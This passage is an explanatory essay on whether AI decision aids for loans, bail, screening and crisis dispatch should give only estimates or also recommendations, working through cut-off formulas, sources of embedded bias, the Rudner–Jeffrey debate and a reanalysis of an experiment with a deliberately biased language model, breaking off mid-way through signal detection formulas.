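# Information-only and verdict-giving AI in high-stakes allocation decisions

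## Estimates, verdicts and embedded bias

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use AI systems to help their staff make allocation decisions, which determine who receives a benefit, a burden or scarce attention. For example, they decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, who needs another scan and who gets an interview. A person still makes the final decision in most cases. Some systems give that person only a prediction or some evidence, while others also recommend an action. Because many of these systems are biased against particular groups, some researchers argue that designers should leave out the recommendation so that the bias affects the final decision less. It is an open question whether this keeps the bias out or only moves it into the prediction, the evidence or the judgement of the person who decides.

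For the same loan application, one version of a bank's software might show a loan officer "12% chance of default" and another might show "refuse". Both versions can use the same model. If she sees the 12%, she has to decide whether that is too much risk for this bank and this loan. She also has to decide whether she believes the figure, since the applicant started a better-paid job last month and the model has no record of it. If she sees "refuse", somebody at the bank has already decided how much risk is too much. She can still lend the money, but doing so now means going against the system.

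Lenders use both estimates and verdicts. As McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025), an algorithm may predict how likely an applicant is to default, the firm may advise its employees to deny applications whose predicted risk is above a threshold, and the employees often make the final decision. In American mortgage lending, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter software returns an explicit recommendation, either "Approve" or "Refer with Caution". According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), a file marked "Refer with Caution" carries more risk than the company accepts for loans that go through the software.

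### Terms

The 12% is an estimate, an output that gives the likelihood or size of something. An estimate on a scale or in bands, such as 1 to 6 or low, moderate and high, is a score. A flag is a cruder output, a yes-or-no mark that a case has some feature, with no action attached. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* says Desktop Underwriter also produces "potential red flag" messages, which point lenders to inconsistencies in a loan file but do not affect the software's recommendation.

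A verdict is an output that names the action to take or the option to choose, such as "refuse". A recommendation is a verdict that a human decision-maker is free to reject. A system has an information-only design if it gives estimates or evidence without naming an action, and a verdict-giving design if it gives a recommendation, with or without the estimate behind it.

A lender turns an estimated 12% risk of default into "refuse" or "accept" by applying a cut-off, the value of an estimate at which the action changes. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a recommendation as the result of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". The mapping is normative because the choice of cut-off depends on a value judgement. A lender with a cut-off of 10% refuses the applicant and a lender with a cut-off of 15% accepts, though both may agree on the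 12% estimate. They disagree about how bad it is to lose money on a loan compared with turning away someone who would have repaid, and a simple formula converts that comparison into a cut-off. More data on borrowers would not settle the disagreement. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, makes the same point about medicine. If a program classifies a mole as "potentially cancerous" and the doctor believes it, she still has to choose between removing the mole, monitoring it and doing nothing further, which takes value judgements about the patient's circumstances.

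Zeiser calls the two kinds of system descriptive and prescriptive. Researchers on automation speak of degrees instead. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a collision-avoidance aid for ships, describes a lower-degree aid as one that only diagnoses the situation and a higher-degree aid as one that also advises what to do. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, contrast recommendation-driven with hypothesis-driven support and illustrate the difference with two forensic analysts. Laura's system suggests a match, highlights the evidence for it and adds a high confidence score. Sergio's system suggests nobody and offers tools for exploring other readings of the data. Both analysts correctly name the same suspect. Benk and Miller worry that Laura, with the match already on her screen, may need less evidence than Sergio before she accuses someone.

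Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose between actions in a given case. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, as when the loan officer reads "refuse" and lends anyway. Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong and the person's own judgement would have been right. In lending, over-reliance on a mistaken "refuse" is very hard to catch, because a refused applicant has no chance to show that they would have repaid. McKay points out that a mistake shows up only after a lenient decision, when the borrower fails to repay or the defendant misses the court date.

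### Why radiology belongs here

Breast screening, like lending and bail, involves allocation, because a radiologist's reading helps determine whom the clinic calls back, whom it treats and whose images get a second look, and radiologists' time is scarce. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the cases that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to Live Science's *A second set of eyes*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, and that both correctly cleared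 98.5% of healthy women.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, used the same software to allocate a different scarce resource, places on the agenda of the meeting that decides on further tests. The study kept both radiologists and added the software as a third reader, so that a score of 10 was enough to put a woman's case before the meeting. The radiologists alone would have sent 1,403 of the 15,356 women's cases to the meeting, and adding the software raised the number to 2,264. The clinics recalled 838 women instead of 689 and found 115 cancers instead of 105. The software gave no instruction to recall or operate, but a rule that the researchers attached to its score determined how much attention each woman's images received.

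### Four settings

Albright places the ways of combining algorithms and people on a spectrum, from least to most reliant on the algorithm. For the loan officer they look like this:

1. She gets no algorithmic information and works from the file and the interview.
2. She gets the prediction, "12% chance of default", and decides.
3. She gets the prediction and a recommendation, "12%, refuse", and decides.
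4. A rule turns the prediction into a refusal and she has no say.

Information-only designs belong in setting 2 and verdict-giving designs in setting 3, but one system can fall under two settings. In MASAI, a rule assigned each case to one reader or two, as in setting 4. The radiologist who opened the images was given a score and some highlighted regions to consider, which is much closer to setting 2.

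To learn what a verdict does, one has to compare 2 with 3 while the prediction stays the same, but most research has made other comparisons. Studies that show algorithms outperforming people compare 1 with 4. Studies of what happens when people receive an algorithm's output compare 1 with either 2 or 3, and often treat 2 and 3 as the same. Legal language can be just as broad. Albright quotes a definition from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, that covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". Comparing 2 with 3 is seldom possible because organisations tend to introduce predictions and recommendations together. Kentucky's courts were an exception that Albright could study, because bail judges there already had risk levels when the state added a recommendation.

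Comparing officers who see only "refuse" with officers who see only "12%" is a poor test of the verdict's effect. The first group gets an instruction but no number, and either difference could change how they behave. A fair test gives both groups the same information and adds the verdict for only one.

### Where bias can sit

Embedded bias is a systematic error or tilt against a group that is built into a system's data, target, cut-off or choice of evidence. The right remedy depends on where the bias is. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with a story about two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague's program predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave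 them. He also collects more data on women, but this does not help, because his program already had enough data on women and the bias was in the ratings.

The colleague's problem is label bias, which arises when a system learns to predict a recorded outcome that is a distorted stand-in for the one that matters. Suresh and Guttag's main example is arrest as a stand-in for crime. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and make more arrests there, so people there end up with longer records for the same conduct. Factory managers who watch one group of workers more closely will likewise record more errors in that group, and may then watch it even more closely. Even accurate records can be a problem if they reflect unjust conditions.

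The smile detector had too little data on one group. Even a perfectly representative sample can have this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of the sample, and the model's estimates for its members will probably be less reliable. Designers can cause a related problem by fitting one model to groups that differ. The blood-sugar measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes varies across ethnic groups in complicated ways, and a model that treats a given reading the same way for everyone may not work well for any group.

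The choice of cut-off can also cause harm, because it determines which applicants a biased estimate affects. Suppose a lender's model overstates one group's default risk by three percentage points. With a cut-off of 10%, the lender wrongly turns away members of that group whose true risk is 8%. With a cut-off of 15%, it lends to those applicants but wrongly turns away members whose true risk is 13%. Some researchers propose different cut-offs for different groups to even out such errors.

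Bias can also enter through the evidence the system displays. Somebody chose which facts appear beside the 12%, and an officer who sees two missed payments but not the hospital stay that explains them gets a misleading picture, even though each fact is true. Finally, the person deciding may be prejudiced or may misuse a sound estimate. Suresh and Guttag call this misuse deployment bias, and cite tools that predict reoffending, which courts have used to help set the length of sentences even though the tools were not designed for that.

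Withholding the verdict removes the cut-off from the system, so the loan officer applies her own, perhaps without realising it. The records, the sample and the choice of evidence stay the same.

### Reading an odds ratio

Researchers often measure bias in decisions with an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the example of a risk of 0.20, which corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises those odds to 0.375. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, in this case 0.375/1.375, or about 0.27. So an odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 20% chance to about 27%, an increase of roughly a third rather than a half. The same ratio raises a 2%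 chance to about 3% and a 50% chance to 60%. Monaghan and colleagues note that the odds ratio always overstates the change in risk, and does so more as the event becomes more common.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 954 participants, 438 of them clinicians, read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and sending the police. Some received advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased to favour the police more often when the man in crisis was African-American or Muslim. When the advice was a recommendation to call the police, clinicians' odds of calling them were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25). Supposing, for illustration, that they called the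 police on 20% of white men, they would call them on about 28% of African-American men, with an interval of 21% to 36%. When the same advice was given as a flag for risk of violence, the researchers found no such gap.

### The argument for withholding verdicts

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough leeway to correct for the model's faults, and that careful design of the advice can therefore reduce the harm from a biased model. They do not set out their reasoning step by step, but it needs four premises to support information-only designs in general.

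1. People follow a verdict more than the same information without one. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a reason why they might. A recommendation can act as a default that is costly to depart from, because a judge who releases a defendant against advice, and sees him commit a new crime, may be in more trouble than a judge who had no advice to ignore.
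2. Given only an estimate, people weigh it well. The loan officer neither ignores the 12% nor treats it as certain, and she adjusts it for things the model could not know, such as the new job, without counting again the things it already took into account.
3. Their discretion is less biased than the verdict would be. The officer need not be free of prejudice for this to hold. She only has to be less prejudiced than the system, in the cases where her judgement replaces its verdict.
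4. The information left behind neither settles nor steers the decision. If the bank forbids any loan above 10%, then "12%" settles the matter as surely as "refuse" does. Steering is subtler. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a doctor who reads a high risk score as a recommendation to order a test, though the score names no action.

Removing the verdict helps only if all four conditions hold. If officers refuse just as often when they see only the 12% estimate, deleting the word "refuse" changes nothing. If they misread the estimate, the bank has replaced a biased verdict with erratic judgement. If they are more prejudiced than the model, giving them more discretion makes the decisions more biased. If the estimate makes them more likely to refuse, any bias in it still affects the applicant.

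Another argument for withholding verdicts does not depend on bias. Zeiser imagines Susan, a recruiter who follows a program's suggestions without understanding how it weighs experience against skills or a commitment to diversity. Her decision rests on value judgements she never endorsed, and Zeiser argues that it is to that extent less her own, which would be true even if the suggestions were excellent.

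## What a verdict adds to an estimate

A verdict applies a cut-off to an estimate. A bank can express the value judgement behind its cut-off as the amount it gains when a borrower repays and the amount it loses when one defaults. It can then calculate the cut-off from these two amounts.

### The cut-off formula

Suppose a $90 loan earns the bank $10 in interest if the borrower repays, and the bank loses the whole $90 if the borrower defaults. Call the probability of default p. Refusing the loan earns nothing, so the bank should lend if its expected gain is bigger than its expected loss:

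(1 − p) × gain > p × loss

Adding p × gain to both sides gives gain > p × (gain + loss), so the bank should lend whenever p is below

cut-off = gain / (gain + loss)

If a bank gains $10 on each repaid loan and loses $90 on each default, its cut-off is a default risk of 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. Among 100 borrowers who each have an 8% risk, about 92 repay and bring in $920, and 8 default and cost $720, so the bank makes $200. With 100 borrowers at 12%, it takes in $880 and loses $1,080, for a net loss of $200. At exactly 10% it breaks even. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters, so a bank that gains $1,000 or loses $9,000 has the same cut-off.

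The cut-off depends on what the bank chooses to count. If the bank also gave some weight to the borrower's interests, and valued a repaid loan at $15 instead of $10, the cut-off would rise to 15/105, or about 14%. An applicant with a 12% risk would then get the loan, although nobody had learned anything new about him.

The formula comes from medicine. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) credits its first derivation to Pauker and Kassirer, who worked out in 1975 and 1980 when to treat a patient who may be ill. The numerator is the harm of treating a healthy patient, and the denominator is that harm plus the harm of leaving an ill patient untreated. Elkan derived the same cut-off for machine learning in 2001.

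In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm, which is 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a treated cancer and 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour. Finding a cancer therefore lowers the percentage by 80 points, and the cut-off for surgery is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Doctors who use this cut-off accept up to 16 unnecessary operations for each cancer they find.

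Any cut-off implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody intended one. A hospital might pick the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest patients in its data. For ADNEX that was 31%, which makes sense only if a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation. Moving from 6% to 31% would raise the share of benign tumours that the model correctly clears from 61% to 85%, but lower the share of cancers that it catches from 98% to 88%. Guideline writers also like memorable numbers. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, a round-number cut-off exposes patients to extra risk if a better-placed one would have led doctors to treat them.

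Wynants and colleagues point out that even a widely accepted cut-off is open to debate. For example, in 2013 two American cardiology bodies lowered the risk at which they advise treatment to prevent heart disease, and a US government-backed task force then raised it.

### Taking the verdict away from a biased system

Suppose again that a model overstates the risk of one group, group B, by three percentage points. An applicant from group B with a true risk of 8% gets an estimate of 11%, which is above the bank's 10% cut-off, so a verdict-giving system shows "refuse". This is a mistake, because the bank makes money on average on applicants with an 8% risk.

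If the bank removes the verdict, the loan officer sees only the estimated default risk of 11%. If she agrees with the bank about how bad a default is compared with refusing a good loan, she also uses a 10% cut-off and refuses. The bias in the estimate therefore affects the applicant just as it did when the bank gave a verdict.

If her own cut-off is 12%, she lends, but only because she is more lenient than the bank. She doesn't know that the model is wrong about group B, so withholding the verdict hasn't led her to correct its error. She will also lend to group A applicants whose risk really is 11%, on whom the bank loses an average of $1 each. And she will refuse a group B applicant whose true risk is 9.5%, because the screen shows 12.5%.

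Her discretion can also add bias. Suppose she uses a cut-off of 12% for group A and 10% for group B, perhaps without realising it. If the screen shows 11% for an applicant from each group, she lends to the group A applicant and refuses the other. If the estimate for group A is accurate, she has lent to the riskier of the two. If the screen had shown the verdict and she had followed it, the bank would have refused both. That would still have been unfair to the group B applicant, but both groups would have faced the same cut-off. Her double standard would also be harder to find than one in the bank's software, because her cut-offs are not written down anywhere.

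In the opposite case, the model accurately puts a group B applicant's risk of default at 8%, but the bank's software applies a cut-off of 5% to group B and 10% to everyone else, so its verdict is "refuse". A 5% cut-off is right only if a default costs 19 times what a repaid loan earns, so the software in effect treats a group B default as costing $190 instead of $90. An officer who sees only the 8% and uses a 10% cut-off for everyone lends, which removes the bias. A single 5% cut-off for all applicants could do similar damage less openly if more of group B's applicants than group A's had risks between 5% and 10%.

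Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a risk-assessment tool to help decide whether to detain or release immigrants. Until June 2017 the tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that actual releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%, and he describes the new software as a policy change that few people could see. However, ICE altered the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the two effects. An information-only version would have dropped the one-sided recommendation but kept any tilt toward detention that ICE had put into the scores.

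Withholding the verdict can remove a bias that enters after the estimate, through the cut-off or the list of actions the system can recommend, but it cannot remove a bias already in the 11% estimate.

Dominitz and Manski make this point more formally. If a prediction model is correct and there is enough data, a researcher can estimate the probabilities and leave a decision-maker to set the cut-offs without making the decisions worse, whatever her values are. This is probably the best theoretical argument for information-only design. But when the model is wrong, choosing the estimate and the cut-off together sometimes gives better decisions than choosing one after the other. In the loan example, a designer who found that the model adds three points to group B's risk could set that group's cut-off at 13%. The verdicts would then be correct, and withholding them would leave the officer with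 a misleading 11%. It would be simpler to correct the estimate itself, but if a bank has corrected only its verdicts, removing them makes things worse.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science debated the same division of labour in the 1950s, when they argued about whether scientists can do their work without making value judgements. One proposal was that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide how to act on them.

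Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements because their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, we would want to be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought it was high enough.

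Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist announces that the batch is safe, she ignores the doctor's stricter standard, and if she rejects it by that standard, she denies the vet a batch good enough for the monkey. If she reports the probability instead, both can apply their own standards.

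Jeffrey also separates believing something from acting on it. For example, a bank may refuse an applicant with a 12% risk of default even though it thinks he would probably repay, because a default costs much more than a repaid loan earns. A system that labelled him a "defaulter" would falsely present this judgement about costs as a fact about him.

Jeffrey objects to giving the same verdict to users with different stakes. He mentions an alternative, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for the doctor and for the vet. His objection therefore applies to a company that sells the same "approve" or "refuse" to a hundred lenders, and much less to a bank whose software uses the bank's own gains and losses.

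Rudner anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. To say that the probability is p, he wrote, is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, and accepting hypotheses takes value judgements. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. This is consistent, but it leaves unclear what the scientist should report. Jeffrey listed the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view and allowed that those difficulties might be fatal to it, but he thought they would still not rescue the idea that scientists should accept hypotheses. In a footnote he conceded a related problem with Rudolf Carnap's theory, which made the probability of a hypothesis a matter of logic. Someone still had to choose which of several functions to calculate it with, and Carnap called that a practical decision.

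Designers of prediction software face the same choice. Dominitz and Manski note that when a common type of model does not fit the facts, the probabilities it gives depend on the method used to fit it, even with unlimited data. So an estimate of 8% partly reflects the choice of method. The designers could report a range instead, say 6% to 10%, but then they would have to decide how sure to be that the range contains the true probability.

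Later philosophers have mostly argued about how much this matters. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that practical limits on how they communicate force them to make value judgements. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends Jeffrey's ideal, provided that the choice of method adds little uncertainty of its own and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the probabilities. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, argues that outside values should have little influence when scientists accept claims, but does not insist on removing that influence entirely.

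The two conditions are a sensible way to judge a loan model. For a common type of loan and a large group of borrowers, a bank may have so many records that any reasonable method gives nearly the same estimate. For a small group with few records, the choice of method could easily move the estimate across the cut-off. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore often works worst for the groups most exposed to biased estimates.

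### Values inside the estimate

Zeiser applies this dispute to AI. He suggests that one way to keep decisions in human hands is to use systems that only describe and leave the value judgements to people. He thinks this helps but is not enough, because designers make value judgements long before anyone sees an output. They decide what the system should predict, how to sample and prepare the data, and whether the results should meet a fairness standard. A lender, for example, could define default as being a month late with a payment or as never repaying. The first definition counts many borrowers with irregular incomes as defaulters even though they eventually repay.

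Zeiser is concerned with whose decision it is. A person's character includes how sure she tries to be, and how carefully she checks that she isn't putting a disadvantaged group at risk, as much as it includes her aims. A loan officer who relies on the 12% has left some of that care to people she has never met. Zeiser admits this is common, since anyone who relies on a scientific study or another person's word does the same. He thinks machine learning is a harder case because its designers often rely on intuitions they never write down. He concludes that ownership of a decision comes in degrees.

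That seems right, but the two designs still differ. The officer who sees "12%" can't change the lender's definition of default, and she may not know that the lender had to choose one. But she can still decide how to weigh a bad loan against a lost customer. If she sees only "refuse", somebody has made both judgements for her and she can't tell them apart.

### Hard cases

Medical researchers such as Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, call information-only formats assistive and verdict-giving formats directive, but many real outputs are harder to classify. A useful test is to imagine two loan officers who agree about the facts but weigh the possible mistakes differently, so that one would lend at any risk below 15% and the other only below 10%. If both can apply their own thresholds without going against the system, its output works as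 information. An output of "12%" passes this test, but "Refuse" fails because the first officer would have to override it to lend.

A yes-or-no flag contains a cut-off, because the system must decide how probable something has to be before it shows the flag. This is what Rudner meant by accepting a hypothesis. Whether the flag also works as a verdict depends on what people can do in response. A loan officer who sees "income not confirmed" can, for example, phone the employer or ask for payslips, but "high risk of default" leaves her little to do except refuse. Adam and colleagues' flag for risk of violence, like the income flag, left the response open.

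A red, amber or green label, which some employers use to report job test results, hides two cut-offs. According to the review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, some researchers separate models that give probabilities from rules that sort patients into risk groups, because the rules already apply a cut-off that weighs benefit against harm. Wynants and colleagues object that everyone in a group then looks the same, so a woman with a 30% risk of cancer may be labelled "low-risk" because the cut-off is slightly higher. Labels also limit an officer's discretion by setting part of her cut-off for her, even when they don't name an action. If green means any risk below 10%, an officer who wants to refuse anyone above 7% can't tell which green applicants to refuse.

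Even so, a label is not a recommendation. The risk levels in Kentucky's bail courts were low, moderate and high. According to Albright, the recommendations that the state added in 2011 advised judges not to set money bail for low-risk or moderate-risk defendants. The state could have limited that advice to low-risk defendants, and until it chose, one judge could have read "moderate" as a reason to set money bail and another as a reason not to.

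**A ranked list.** Suppose the bank has money for only 20 loans this month and the software lists 100 applicants from safest to riskiest. The list names no action, but if the officer starts at the top and stops when the money runs out, the ranking determines who gets a loan and the cut-off is the number of loans available. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) separates cut-offs that match capacity from cut-offs that depend only on a model's accuracy and on fixed inputs, such as the relative cost of errors, and so don't change with the number of places. With a list, an applicant ranked 21st is refused even if her risk is 3%, and with the same estimate she gets a loan next month if the bank has more money. If many applicants have similar risks, a bias of three points could push a group B applicant down dozens of places, and the officer wouldn't see how close the risks were unless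 the list also showed them.

Zeiser describes a program that uses physicians' past decisions to estimate how likely they would be to choose each treatment for a patient with breast cancer. Although its output is a set of probabilities, it gives a verdict by majority vote, and its developers suggest that doctors can read the probabilities as recommendation scores. A loan system that worked this way would show something like "87% of officers would refuse", which mixes the applicant's risk with those officers' cut-offs and prejudices. An officer who weighed the possible outcomes differently couldn't extract the risk from it.

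**A probability with the cut-off marked.** If a loan officer's screen shows a 12% risk of default next to a cut-off of 10%, she can form her own view, but lending means exceeding the cut-off. The display is a recommendation with its reasoning attached. It makes little difference whether the cut-off is on the screen or in a handbook. An American guideline advises doctors to consider preventive drugs for women whose five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%, and a public calculator gives women's risk without naming an action. Dominitz and Manski's account of the guideline suggests that, for a doctor who knows it, the calculator's estimate comes close to a verdict. Designers who want an information-only system therefore need to ask what its users already know. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which some intensive-care and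 emergency physicians preferred a summary of the patient's information even to a bare risk score, because a score could challenge their authority.

A default that takes effect unless someone objects is the strongest kind of verdict short of full automation. Suppose the software sends the refusal letter at five o'clock unless the loan officer stops it. The output is still a recommendation, because she is free to lend. But if she is tired or busy and does nothing, she has refused the loan, whereas an ordinary recommendation would still have required her to decide. According to NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, ICE's tool worked much like this after 2017. It recommended detention automatically, and an officer who wanted to release someone had to override it by hand. In Hausman's slightly less absolute account, the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor, but it recommended detention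 more than nine times in ten.

The ICE records also suggest that the default was only one reason people stayed in detention. Officers were already inclined to detain before the change, overriding the tool's release recommendations well over half the time and almost never overriding its recommendations to detain. After the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who still ordered a release.

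## Experiments that compare advice with and without a verdict

The first premise of the argument for withholding verdicts is that people follow advice more when it includes a verdict than when it gives the same information without one. Adam and colleagues' crisis-hotline experiment comes closer than most studies to a fair test of this premise.

### The same output in two wordings

Each participant read eight call summaries. The researchers randomly assigned the race and religion of the man in crisis, so the same summary could describe a white man to one participant and an African-American man to another. They told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent and to send medical help otherwise. A violent patient may injure a medical team, and a police response may endanger a patient who is not violent.

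The advice came from GPT-2, an early large language model. Adam and colleagues trained it further on 2,000 short example sentences, which was enough to create the bias. An unbiased version suggested the police equally often for each group. Some participants read recommendations, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", on exactly the calls for which the model would have recommended the police, so both formats gave the same yes-or-no information. The instructions also linked calling the police to possible violence, so a participant who believed the flag knew to call them.

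Four groups received advice, one for each combination of two models and two formats, and a fifth group decided without advice. Each group had 79 to 102 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts. The table shows the odds of calling the police for an African-American man relative to a white man, and for a Muslim man relative to a man whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

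| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, race | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, religion | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts, race | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, religion | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

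All four intervals for recommendations lie above 1, and all the others include 1. The unbiased model produced no significant gap in either format. Clinicians did little better than non-experts, although some of them have to decide at work whether a patient is dangerous enough to restrain.

The researchers also measured adherence, meaning how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that the participant called them.

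| Participants | Unbiased model, recommendation | Unbiased model, flag | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

Suppose clinicians call the police in response to 20% of calls when the unbiased model doesn't suggest it. A recommendation from the model to do so would raise that to about 41%, and a flag would raise it to about 28%.

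### Better judgement or weaker advice

Adam and colleagues attribute their result to the leeway that flags allow, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people take less notice of flags whether the model is right or wrong. Clinicians followed even the unbiased model less when its advice came as a flag (1.57 against 2.74), though it had no bias for them to correct. Non-experts barely responded to flags from either model, which protected their decisions from the model's bias but would also have kept them from using any good advice it gave.

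The clinicians showed better evidence of judgement, because they followed flags from the unbiased model and ignored flags from the biased one. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the biased model suggested the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. But the gap between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline statistically significant. If flags from both models had the same effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty. It would also be a little surprising if the clinicians had recognised the biased model's advice as bad, because *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

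The explanation matters because, if flags are simply weaker advice, they help when the model is worse than the person and do harm when it is better. A bank whose model predicts default more accurately and more evenly than its loan officers would lose by presenting the predictions in a format the officers ignore.

A significant gap under recommendations and no significant gap under flags do not show that the two formats differ, because the second gap might be real but too small for the study to detect. Adam and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group and reported no test of one format against the other. In a rough test based on the published intervals, the odds ratio for race among clinicians was 1.38 times as large under recommendations as under flags, with an interval of about 0.80 to 2.36, so chance could easily explain the difference. Among non-experts it was 1.52 times as large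 (0.96 to 2.40). Pooling the two groups gives 1.46 (1.03 to 2.07), an interval that only just excludes 1. The evidence of a difference is stronger for religion, where the odds ratio was 1.89 times as large for clinicians (1.08 to 3.30) and 2.07 times as large for non-experts (1.28 to 3.35).

The same calculation gives a much clearer result for adherence. With the biased model, the effect of a recommendation on clinicians' odds of calling the police was more than three times that of a flag (3.24, with an interval of 1.75 to 5.99), and for non-experts it was nearly four times. The experiment therefore supports the first premise well, but the evidence that the choice of format changes how people treat African-American men is weaker than the study's abstract suggests.

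The flags and recommendations also differed in how often they appeared, as well as in whether they gave a verdict. People who got recommendations received advice on every call, whereas those who got flags saw nothing when the model classified the call as needing only medical help. They may not notice that a missing flag also gives them information about the call.

The flags worked as well as they did partly because people who ignored them fell back on unbiased decisions. Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts were more likely to call the police on African-American or Muslim men. In MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam says this does not mean that humans are unbiased, only that the way the summaries conveyed race and religion was not strong enough to bring their biases out. The summaries stated race outright. At least one mentioned that the man was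 a practising Muslim to explain why he had not drunk alcohol or taken drugs, which is also a reason to expect less trouble from him. A name, an accent or a photograph might have had a different effect. If the participants had been prejudiced, the flags would have left them free to act on it. The third premise, that people's discretion is less biased than the verdict, was true in this experiment, but that does not show it is true of loan officers or judges.

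In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated landing approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display. This agrees with the first premise, but it also shows that a wrong description can do harm without a verdict. The sample was small, and the study dealt with malfunctioning equipment rather than bias against a group of people.

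### The standard of evidence

Counting how often people call the police can't show whether advice makes them better at recognising danger or just readier to act on a suspicion. Signal detection theory separates the two. Imagine an analyst who examines 100 guilty suspects and 100 innocent ones. Her hit rate, H, is the share of guilty suspects she identifies, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of innocent suspects she accuses. The theory assumes that the evidence against each suspect has a certain strength, that this strength follows one bell curve for innocent people and another, further along, for guilty people, and that she accuses anyone whose evidence passes a line she has drawn. Benk and Miller calculate two quantities from the rates:

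d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

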